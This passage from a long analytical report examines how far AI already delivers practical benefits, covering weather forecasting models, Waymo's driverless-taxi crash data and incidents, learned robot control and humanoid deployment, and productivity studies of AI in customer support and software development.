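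Learned models also tend to have coarser grids. Google DeepMind's cyclone model works at 28 km, about three times the spacing of ECMWF's main conventional forecast. Its developers say they don't fully understand how it predicts a hurricane's winds so well at that resolution. In 2025, AIFS predicted hurricanes' paths well, but its forecasts of their strength were worse than a simple estimate based on past storms.

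Weather agencies still need their conventional models. The ERA5 training data comes from a conventional model combined with observations. According to *AIFS* (2024), learned models also rely on conventional systems for the starting conditions of each real-time forecast. Researchers have begun to build models that work directly from observations, but for now a government that cut its conventional system to save money would also damage its AI forecasts.

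### Why the benefit came quickly

AIFS went into service 26 months after the GraphCast paper appeared, about as long as the gap between rentosertib's phase 2a and phase 3 trials. Like AlphaFold, weather models had decades of shared data and an objective test, but the weather test also repeats every day. An agency that runs a new model twice a day has 730 global forecasts to check after a year.

Trying out a new model was also safe, because an agency can run it beside the old one for months, compare both with the actual weather and publish only the forecasts it trusts. The National Weather Service says the Hurricane Center tested its AI tools this way before using them for decisions. Drug trials are riskier because patients have to take the drug before anyone knows whether it works. The weather agencies also already had the staff, the computers and the public's attention, so a better model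 could improve their forecasts without anyone building a new service.

Frequent checks make faults easier to find and fix. After its AIFS model predicted hurricane strength badly in 2025, ECMWF introduced a simple correction in August 2026. Local 10 reports that the correction cut the error to a third in tests on the previous year's storms, although it doesn't yet apply to the ensemble.

The monsoon reaches each district only once a year, so researchers get few chances to learn from their forecasts of it. They have to test their models mostly on past years that they left out of the training data. Finding out whether a forecast helped a farmer takes even longer, because the harvest comes months later and pests, seed and prices also affect how well the farmer does.

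## Driverless taxis and road injuries

Driverless cars can learn partly in simulation and with a supervisor at the wheel, but they eventually have to drive among people who never agreed to take part in a test. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its cars have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers.

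### How the car drives

A Waymo car has cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Its software matches what these sensors detect to a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, which Waymo prepares before it opens a service area. The software then estimates what everyone nearby might do next. For example, a cyclist coming up behind a parked van will probably swing out, but may stop. The planning software compares possible paths for the car against these predictions, chooses one that is safe, legal and reasonably quick, and repeats the process many times a second.

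Engineers at first wrote much of the driving software as rules. Neural networks took over recognising objects, then predicting movements, and they now do much of the planning too. MotionLM, which Waymo researchers described in 2023, predicts the movements of several road users step by step, much as a language model predicts words.

When the car's software can't work out a situation, it can request help from a person in a remote centre. Waymo says these people give the software extra information about the car's surroundings, while the software continues to drive.

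### What to compare it with

Human crash rates come from police reports, but American regulators estimate that police never hear of about 32% of crashes with injuries and 60% of those with only property damage. Waymo has to report far smaller incidents. Until June 2025, federal rules covered any physical contact, so a raw comparison would count minor contacts involving Waymo's cars but mostly more serious crashes involving human drivers.

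Waymo mostly gets around this by comparing only serious crashes, which are harder to hide. For crashes with any injury, it also adjusts the human rate:

estimated rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − 0.32)

This adjustment raises the human rate by 47%. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, instead of 82%.

Location matters too, because a mile in a crowded city centre is riskier than one in a suburb. Waymo divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the share of its own driving done there:

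benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in area *k* × human crash rate in area *k*)

If Waymo did 80% of its driving in a city centre where human drivers have four crashes per million miles, and 20% in a suburb where they have one, the benchmark would be 3.4 crashes per million miles. The benchmark leaves out freeways and covers only passenger vehicles. It can't be adjusted for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

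### Waymo's own results

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company's latest release compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance:

| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
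| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are approximate because they account for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for uncertainty in the benchmark. The count of three could rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after it has the police report.

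The cars do best at junctions, where they have had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. They have had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction is smaller, 48%, for rear-end crashes, and a car can't do much to avoid being hit from behind.

### What insurers and outsiders found

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with people driving newer cars, which have better safety equipment. Claims are a useful second measure because they don't depend on police reports, but the study wasn't independent of Waymo.

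The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded non-profit, did the most independent study. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes of automated cars and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The study is a preprint and still relies on Waymo for the mileage.

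The reduction in all reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about what counts as reportable may explain this. The choice of benchmark probably also matters. Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area around San Francisco, where human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71, or about 4.6 before the adjustment for unreported crashes. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks nearly agree without that adjustment. Waymo's weighting is reasonable if its cars mostly drive on San Francisco's busiest streets, but it has a large effect on the city's benchmark. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was still 76% below the lower benchmark.

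Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all American operators, looked at crashes above a certain severity. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, the 28% rose to 44%, which accounts for about two fifths of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen just as much. That is a good answer, though some of the safety benefit still comes from taxis being empty.

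All of these comparisons are with human drivers in general, including drunk and distracted ones. A careful, sober driver would be harder to beat, but nobody has the mileage data to say by how much.

### Why deaths are still too few

In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were half as likely to be in a fatal crash, they would have had about three, and the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance. Only a count of zero or one would be clear evidence that Waymo's rate was lower.

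Researchers would need about 1.2 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the death rate. Reaching that total would take over four more years at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported earlier in 2026, or less if the fleet keeps growing. For now, Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries.

### What a tenth of American driving would mean

Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. Suppose driverless cars took over a tenth of that, or 320 billion miles. Of Waymo's five cities, Phoenix has the lowest benchmark for human drivers, at 0.10 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in 32,000 such crashes a year over the same distance. A 95% reduction would prevent about 30,000 of them.

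This result depends mainly on whether the 95% reduction holds elsewhere. Much American driving is on freeways, on country roads or in snow, where Waymo has little or no record. If a smaller reduction there brought the average down to 50%, the cars would prevent 16,000 crashes. Extra traffic matters less as long as the cars are very safe. If driving empty between passengers added 50% to the distance they covered, they would still prevent nearly 30,000 crashes with a 95% reduction, but only 8,000 with a 50% reduction.

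The actual benefit so far is tiny. Waymo estimates that it prevents one serious-injury crash about every eight days, or roughly 45 a year.

### School buses, roadworks and floods

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. The Austin school district recorded 19 times when Waymo cars failed to stop, including once when a pupil was crossing the road. Waymo updated its software and issued a recall in December 2025. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Federal investigators are also looking into a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school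 in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. It began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed in July. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned its cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three cars had entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes, and was still working on a fix for that problem a day later, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway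 lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo cars have also driven into flooded streets, which led the company to pause service in parts of Georgia and Texas in May. Others stalled at dead traffic lights during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an aggregated news report, says staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and one emergency vehicle was delayed for 40 minutes.

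Few of these failures appear in the crash figures. A car that blocks an ambulance may cause serious harm without hitting anyone, and passing a stopped school bus usually doesn't lead to a crash. The published comparison also excludes freeways, so it can't settle the argument with California. Because every car runs much the same software, a single fault can affect the whole fleet, though one update can also remove it from every car.

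Driverless taxis are already a benefit within reach on mapped city streets in places with little snow. This is less clear for freeways, where Waymo thought it had fixed the problem but had not. The remaining freeway work looks like narrow engineering on roadworks and police signals, but it might have looked that way in May too.

### Seventeen years from prototype to fleet

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. It started charging passengers in the Phoenix suburbs in late 2018, mostly with a safety driver on board, and opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020. It reached its first million driverless miles only in early 2023 but has grown much faster since. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the company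 now operates in 13 areas.

Waymo drives 4 million miles a week, only about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive. If it doubled its driving every year, it would take nearly 11 years to reach a tenth of the American total. Each new area needs maps, testing, depots and cars. Waymo doesn't publish what a car costs, but in 2021 John Krafcik, then its chief executive, compared the price of a fully equipped one to that of a Mercedes S-Class, which sold for more than $100,000. Cheaper cars would probably speed up Waymo's growth more than better driving software would.

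Operators can also quickly lose permission to run driverless taxis. In California, one state agency licenses the cars to drive and another licenses them to carry passengers. A bad crash can end a programme. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Waymo's record doesn't show that its rivals' cars are safe. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't work out a crash rate for a company that keeps its mileage private. Teoh and colleagues want mileage reports to be compulsory, which would require a rule change but no new technology.

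### The people who drive for a living

There is little good evidence yet on how driverless taxis affect drivers' earnings, but trip data from California allow a rough estimate of how many drivers' work Waymo does. Passengers there requested 3.9 million Waymo trips in the last three months of 2025, 40% more than in the previous quarter, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of them, or about 286,000 a week. At two trips an hour, a driver working 40 hours a week would complete 80, so Waymo did the work of roughly 3,600 full-time drivers. The number of drivers displaced is smaller, because some of those trips would not have happened without Waymo.

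California has several hundred thousand ride-hailing drivers, most of them part-time. They are more likely to wait longer between fares than to lose a job outright, and unemployment figures would miss much of the lost income. Waymo needs people to clean, charge, repair and remotely assist its cars, but these jobs are tied to depots and shifts and may not suit someone who drove for the flexible hours.

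## General-purpose robots in factories, warehouses and homes

Makers of general-purpose robots hope to automate work such as cleaning and charging driverless taxis next. In one respect this is harder than driving, because a robot tidying the back seat has to pick up objects that may be soft, slippery or half hidden, whereas a car is supposed to avoid touching anything. Robots trained with machine learning can now fold laundry and make coffee in tests, but few do regular paid work, and most figures on their performance come from their makers.

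### From fixed motions to learned ones

About 4.7 million industrial robots were operating in factories at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most are arms that repeat a programmed movement. A clamp or conveyor puts every part in the same position, so the arm can weld the same spot thousands of times without a camera to find it. This is fast and very reliable, but a new product may require new clamps and new programming. The method doesn't work for something like a crumpled shirt, because its shape is different each time.

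A vision-language-action model works out the robot's movements from what the cameras show, so the shirt can lie anywhere within reach. The user can change the task by changing the instruction. *π0* (2024), an announcement by Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that builds such models, paraphrases an old observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec: chess and even drug discovery are "easy" for AI, while folding a shirt or clearing a table is among the hardest problems in engineering.

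### How one model moves a robot

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a Physical Intelligence model that controls a wheeled robot with two arms and simple two-fingered grippers. If someone asks it to put the dishes in the sink, it works like this:

1. The model receives the instruction, images from the robot's cameras and the positions of its joints.
2. A vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web, writes the next small task in words, such as "pick up the plate".
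3. A smaller network, the action expert, turns this into a short burst of movement commands. Each command is a set of 18 or 19 numbers for the arms, grippers, wheels and torso.
4. Simple controllers drive the motors towards these targets, 50 times a second. The model then looks at new images and produces the next burst.

The company's later model, π0.7, produces 50 commands at a time, but the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before it gets a new batch (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). On most of the robots tested, a new batch arrives every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so the robot can adjust almost at once if a plate starts to slip.

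The action expert works much like a diffusion model. In training, it sees a blend of a recorded burst of movement *a* and random noise *ω*:

*x* = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ω*

Here *τ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the real movement remains. The network learns to predict the difference between *ω* and *a* from the blend, the images and the small task. To move the robot, π0.5 starts with pure noise and turns it into a usable movement in ten steps. This method avoids averaging different movements together, the kind of averaging that made early weather models' forecasts too smooth. If half the demonstrators reached round a cup from the left and half from the right, an average movement would knock it over.

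The training examples come mostly from people who steer robots by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. Black and colleagues had only about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots doing housework, from about 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from elsewhere, including other kinds of robot and captioned pictures from the web. The model did much worse without the data from other robots. Without the web data, it was worse at handling kinds of object that were absent from the robot recordings.

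The team then tried π0.5 in three real homes not in the training data. It put dishes in sinks, clothes in laundry baskets and objects in drawers, mostly in two to five minutes. Scores roughly measure the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink would get about 50%. In mock homes, a model trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained in the test homes. This is good evidence that a robot can cope with an unfamiliar room, at least for simple tidying.

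### Improvement by practice

A robot that only imitates people also copies their hesitations, and a small mistake can leave it in a position that none of the demonstrations covered. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π⋆0.6*, therefore let the robot practise. It attempts a task many times, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to estimate how many time steps remain until the task is done. Training then compares this estimate before and after each movement:

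advantage = steps left before − steps left after − steps taken

Suppose the network estimates that 100 steps remain. If ten steps later it estimates 80, the robot has saved ten steps and the advantage is +10. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the estimate rises to 105, the advantage is −15. In the training data, movements with an advantage above a threshold are labeled "positive" and the rest "negative", and the model learns from both. When the robot is in use, its instructions include the word "positive", so it produces the kind of movement that saved time in the training data.

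Practice roughly halved the failures on the hardest tasks and more than doubled successes per hour. The robots succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the most difficult laundry, a button-up shirt. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. But the time limits were generous, at 200 seconds for a T-shirt and ten minutes for a cardboard box.

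Practice also takes a lot of time and labor. For the boxes, Amin and colleagues collected 960 attempts in each of two rounds. At up to ten minutes each, the attempts took as much as 320 hours of robot time for one task, and people had to score each attempt and put things back for the next.

π0.7 removes some of this cost. It learned from the practice recordings of earlier models, including failures, with notes on the speed and quality of each attempt. Ai and colleagues found that this single model matched the separately trained specialists at folding laundry, building boxes and making espresso. It also followed most instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that it had not seen before. It often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar ones with a new robot.

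The robot couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to. A person had to talk it through the job with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used those instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next small task, and the robot did about as well without that help. They say they can't be sure which tasks are new to the robot, because the training data may include similar movements.

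In the company's most direct comparison with people, its model and ten human operators folded shirts using a heavy industrial robot. The operators averaged 375 hours of experience steering robots, but neither they nor the model had folded a shirt with this one before. The model succeeded 80% of the time and the operators 80.6%, so the software can use the machine about as well as a skilled operator trying it for the first time. Someone folding by hand would still be much faster and would hardly ever fail.

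Physical Intelligence ran all these tests itself. Independent testing should become easier, because in October 2026 it opened a trial service that lets other companies run its latest models on their own robots.

### Why 99% is not enough

Most useful jobs consist of many steps, and one failure can spoil the whole job. If a robot gets each step right with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the chance that it completes *n* steps without a mistake is

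*P* = *p*ⁿ

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finishing a 50-step job. To finish 95% of such jobs, it has to get about 99.9% of the steps right, which means making a tenth as many errors.

If a robot notices its mistakes and can repeat any failed step once, a step fails for good only once in 10,000 times, and the robot finishes 99.5% of the jobs. Retrying helps when a sock slips out of the gripper, but not when a plate breaks. If a home robot handles 30 plates a day and drops one in a thousand, the family loses about one a month.

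How much labor a robot saves a business depends on how often a person has to step in. Physical Intelligence and Weave Robotics put a laundry-folding robot to work at a cleaning company, and RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that it ran on its own 92% of the time. The other 8% would be about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If a person can help remotely whenever a robot gets stuck, one person could in theory look after about 12 robots. In practice the number would be lower, because some robots would get stuck at the same time. If someone has to stand beside each robot in case it fails, the business saves no labor. In the same trials, a warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour, or about one every 22 seconds.

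### Robots with jobs

Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had a million robots in its warehouses. Most are wheeled machines that carry shelves or packages along planned routes, and they don't need a vision-language-action model. Putting goods on shelves and taking them off has been harder to automate. Amazon's Vulcan robot uses cameras and force sensors to push items into crowded fabric bins. The company says Vulcan can handle about three quarters of the types of item it stocks and alerts a worker when it can't handle one. Amazon's engineers reported in 2025 that the system had put away more than 500,000 items at about human speed. These figures all come from Amazon, and Vulcan is too specialised to work in a kitchen.

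Humanoid robots have a much shorter record. The American company Figure tested its robots for 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture for ordinary robots to weld. Figure says they loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. That is about 125 ten-hour shifts, or one on roughly half the weekdays in the period. In April 2025, *Fortune* reported that Figure's chief executive had spoken of a fleet at the plant, but BMW said only one robot was working at a time. The trial shows that a humanoid can do one repetitive factory job for months, but a cheaper arm on a fixed base might have done it too.

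Another American company, Agility Robotics, announced in November 2025 that its humanoids had moved 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia. The contract began in June 2024, so the robots there together averaged about 280 crates per working day, which one person could probably move in a few hours.

In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for homes. 1X staff can control the robot remotely for chores it can't do on its own. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it that month, a person was controlling it the whole time. Buyers may therefore be paying for housework done by a remote worker who can see inside their homes.

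### Who buys humanoids

China makes nearly all the world's humanoid robots. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites an estimate by the research company IDC that nearly 25,000 were shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Other counts differ widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists two worldwide estimates, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that China alone shipped more than 30,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese body put China's total above 40,000. The researchers and the industry groups may be counting different kinds of machine, and the industry groups have a reason to prefer a high number.

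American companies have shipped very few humanoid robots. According to IDC figures reported in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ (*Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı*), China's AgiBot shipped about 8,600 and Unitree 5,000, while Figure shipped dozens. Agility, 1X and Boston Dynamics were still mainly developing their products. Chinese customers bought 78% of all humanoids sold.

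It is hard to tell from these sales what the robots actually do. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* that industry, tourism, research and education all use them regularly, but people in the robot business caution that mass production is not the same as commercial success. Yeniçağ reports that part of the Chinese demand comes from government-backed "robot schools", which train AI systems for robots. These schools buy robots to produce data, so the purchases count as sales even though the robots aren't yet doing the work they are training for. AgiBot has proposed a measure of useful physical output, the "Worken", to go beyond the number of machines sold, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share, Outpaces Rivals*. Hours of paid work and the number of human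 interventions would be simpler measures and easier for outsiders to check.

### What holds the robots back

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there were no comparable records of physical movements, such as how much to bend a wrist when lifting a pan. The roboticist Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robot data are growing fast but are still far behind. *ActionCodec2* (2026), a paper on encoding robot movements, cites a Xiaomi model trained on more than 100,000 hours (about 11 years) of real-world recordings.

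An hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of movement, so robots may need far less than 100,000 years of data. The Xiaomi recordings represent about 50 years of full-time work for one person, which a large company can easily afford. Matching Goldberg's figure the same way would take more than 400,000 years of full-time work. Companies are therefore looking for cheaper data, such as videos of people doing housework, simulations, and recordings from robots already at work. Videos don't show how hard a person is gripping, and simulators still model cloth and friction poorly.

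Most of Physical Intelligence's robots have two-fingered grippers and no sense of touch. They can pick up a plate, but would struggle to find a coin in a pocket. Better hands are coming onto the market. City News Service reports that AgiBot's spin-off AgiLink has made more than 15,000 robot hands, and that the company calls its latest hand the first with touch sensing over its whole surface. But a hand with many joints has more parts that can break, and the AI model controlling it needs new training data.

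Power is a simpler problem, but still a nuisance. Unitree's G1, a humanoid 127 cm tall, runs for about two hours on a charge, according to the Russian report *Unitree G1 — самый продаваемый человекоподобный роботом в мире (по версии самой Unitree)* (2026). An eight-hour shift would use four full batteries. A stationary robot can plug into the wall, and a wheeled robot can carry a heavier battery than one that has to balance on legs.

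Reliability is now a bigger obstacle to using humanoid robots than their purchase price. Yeniçağ gives an average price of $29,600, down from $37,000. If a robot worked 2,000 hours a year for three years, it would cost about $5 an hour, before repairs and electricity. At half a person's speed, it would cost about $10 to do what a person does in an hour. If it were so unreliable that someone paid $20 an hour had to watch it the whole time, the same work would cost about $50.

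Safety concerns limit where robots can work. Factories usually keep powerful arms behind fences, and arms that share a space with people must operate at limited speed and force. If something goes wrong, a safety system can stop an arm by cutting its power, but a two-legged humanoid falls over when it loses power, possibly onto someone. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and hits the ground with about 16 times the energy. The International Organization for Standardization has been working on a safety standard for robots that have to balance. Until regulators and insurers have rules they trust, many humanoids will have to work in areas closed to people, which removes much of the reason for giving them a human shape.

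### Will more data be enough?

Many people who build robots that learn from data expect them to improve with more of it, as language models did. The American company Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of recordings and that its models' errors in predicting the next movement fell steadily as the data grew. Better predictions don't necessarily mean that a robot finishes more jobs. Physical Intelligence has more direct evidence that varied data helps. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their data and retrained the model, it did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Removing a random fifth did far less damage.

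Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks companies building humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, while most of these companies train their robots on video. He describes an experiment in which a person lit a match in seven seconds, but took about four times as long when her fingertips were numbed, even though she could still see. He also warns people to stay well away from full-sized walking robots. He expects the successful "humanoids" of 15 years from now to have wheels, grippers and several kinds of sensor.

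The results so far support parts of both views. π0.7 folds shirts and makes espresso with cameras and simple grippers, so much useful work needs less touch than one might expect from Brooks's essay. But Amazon gave Vulcan force sensors because vision alone wasn't enough for crowded bins, and Physical Intelligence's robots already have the grippers, and often the wheels, that Brooks recommends. The disagreement is mainly about delicate work with fingers, such as threading a needle or fastening a child's coat. A good test would be to train two robots that differ only in whether they have touch sensors, give them the same number of training hours, and compare them on such tasks.

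### Could robots keep improving if frontier AI stopped?

Some people argue that today's AI already has enough general intelligence for much manual work, and that the rest is ordinary engineering. On this view, companies still need to choose good robot designs, mass-produce the robots and train them for particular jobs, but they could do all of this during a pause.

The design of π0.7 supports this argument. Its vision-language part is Gemma 3, an open Google model from early 2025 with about 4 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models have. The previous model, π0.6, also used Gemma 3, so the improvement came from more varied data, better labels, memory and pictures of the intended result, not from a smarter language model. Engineers could keep making improvements like these for years, but they would need computing power, which would become more expensive if a pause restricted the supply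 of chips.

General-purpose robots still need more than ordinary engineering. Physical Intelligence wrote in February 2026 that many of the components needed for a useful robot are "major open research problems". The company has an interest in calling these problems difficult because it sells a solution to them, but its own success rates of 60% to 80% on unfamiliar work support that claim. Nobody knows whether more data will raise these rates to 99.9% or whether robots will need a new method. Robots that do repetitive work in warehouses and factories, with a person available to help, are already nearly within reach, but a robot that can run a household alone is not.

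In its boldest form, the argument is that robots will replace at least a tenth of manual labour by 2030, even if frontier AI stops advancing in 2027. Roughly 40 million Americans work in factories, warehouses, transport, construction, repair and cleaning, so a tenth would be 4 million jobs in the United States alone. IDC expects companies to ship 750,000 humanoids worldwide in 2030. If shipments rise steadily to that level from about 50,000 in 2026, the total by the end of 2030 will be about 1.5 million. Even if all of them went to the United States and each did the work of two people, they would replace only 3 million workers. Driverless vehicles and other types of robot could add to that, but most humanoids now go to Chinese customers, and no one has publicly shown one doing a person's full job.

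## Automating office work and software

A general-purpose model can attempt much office work without better robots, because the work already happens on a screen. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts about 62% of American workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs, the jobs that current AI affects most. Researchers have studied AI in such jobs for several years and found large gains on single tasks but much smaller gains in finished products.

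### An early result from customer support

The first large study of generative AI in a real workplace covered about 5,200 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. From late 2020, the company gradually gave them a tool based on an early OpenAI language model. During customer chats, the tool suggested replies that agents could edit or ignore. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond compared agents who had the tool with those who didn't have it yet, and compared each agent's work before and after getting it.

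The 2023 version of "Generative AI at Work" found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems customer support agents solved per hour by 14% on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 34%, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. With the tool, agents with two months' experience did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. The tool had been trained on past chats, so it probably passed on some of the best agents' habits to beginners.

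Customer support suits this kind of help because the problems are short and similar, and it is soon clear whether the customer is satisfied. The model was far weaker than today's and only made suggestions, whereas AI agents now do whole software tasks.

### Twice as many pull requests

Early studies of whether AI speeds up programming had conflicting results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which developers using AI finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster, and a study in which experienced open-source developers using AI were 19% slower.

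He and colleagues followed one company for much longer. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a one-year target of using AI to double the number of pull requests each of them got accepted. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check. The researchers had data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed.

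The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice, but doubled only after roughly nine months of use. With strict controls for other changes at the company, output rose to about 1.5 times the earlier level. Senior and junior developers gained about equally, unlike the customer-support agents.

Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to raise the number of pull requests their boss counted, since the added pull requests were larger than before and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of its effect remains uncertain. The company also paid for AI tools without limits on use, and He and colleagues regard its results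 as an upper bound for the industry. Even at this company, developers gained very little when they worked on old code, which many companies depend on.

The extra work fell on code reviewers. Each handled about twice as many pull requests, and more and more of them approved changes without comment. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers were covering more pull requests than human reviewers were. The company did not have to undo or repair a larger share of its changes, although some faults take years to appear.

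Open-source projects are under a similar strain. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though maintainers may have looked at some of these without commenting. AI agents wrote most of the comments in the recorded reviews.

### From code to software that people use

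A pull request is still several steps away from a change that customers would notice. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the whole process for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many of today's apparent non-users may be using AI privately.

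The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines, the first agents write code alongside the developer, and later ones take a task away and work on it alone. Developers who had adopted all three produced these multiples of their expected output:

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
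| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Lines of code are a poor measure of work, because AI may write longer code for the same job. But the gains keep shrinking at later stages of development, from 180% more commits to 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work left at each stage. Someone has to decide what to build, check that the parts fit together and take responsibility for releasing the result. More code can't easily make up for a shortage of this work. Economists express how easily one input can replace another as the elasticity of substitution. It is zero if the two are needed in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels, and very large if either will do. The researchers estimate it at 0.25 for AI output and human effort. In a simplified version with one stage and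 equal weights, that gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If human effort stays at 1 and code doubles from 1 to 2, output rises by 21%. If code increases 17-fold, output rises by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it further. The full model joins several such stages together and lets AI help with some of the later ones, so its numbers differ, but it has the same kind of ceiling.

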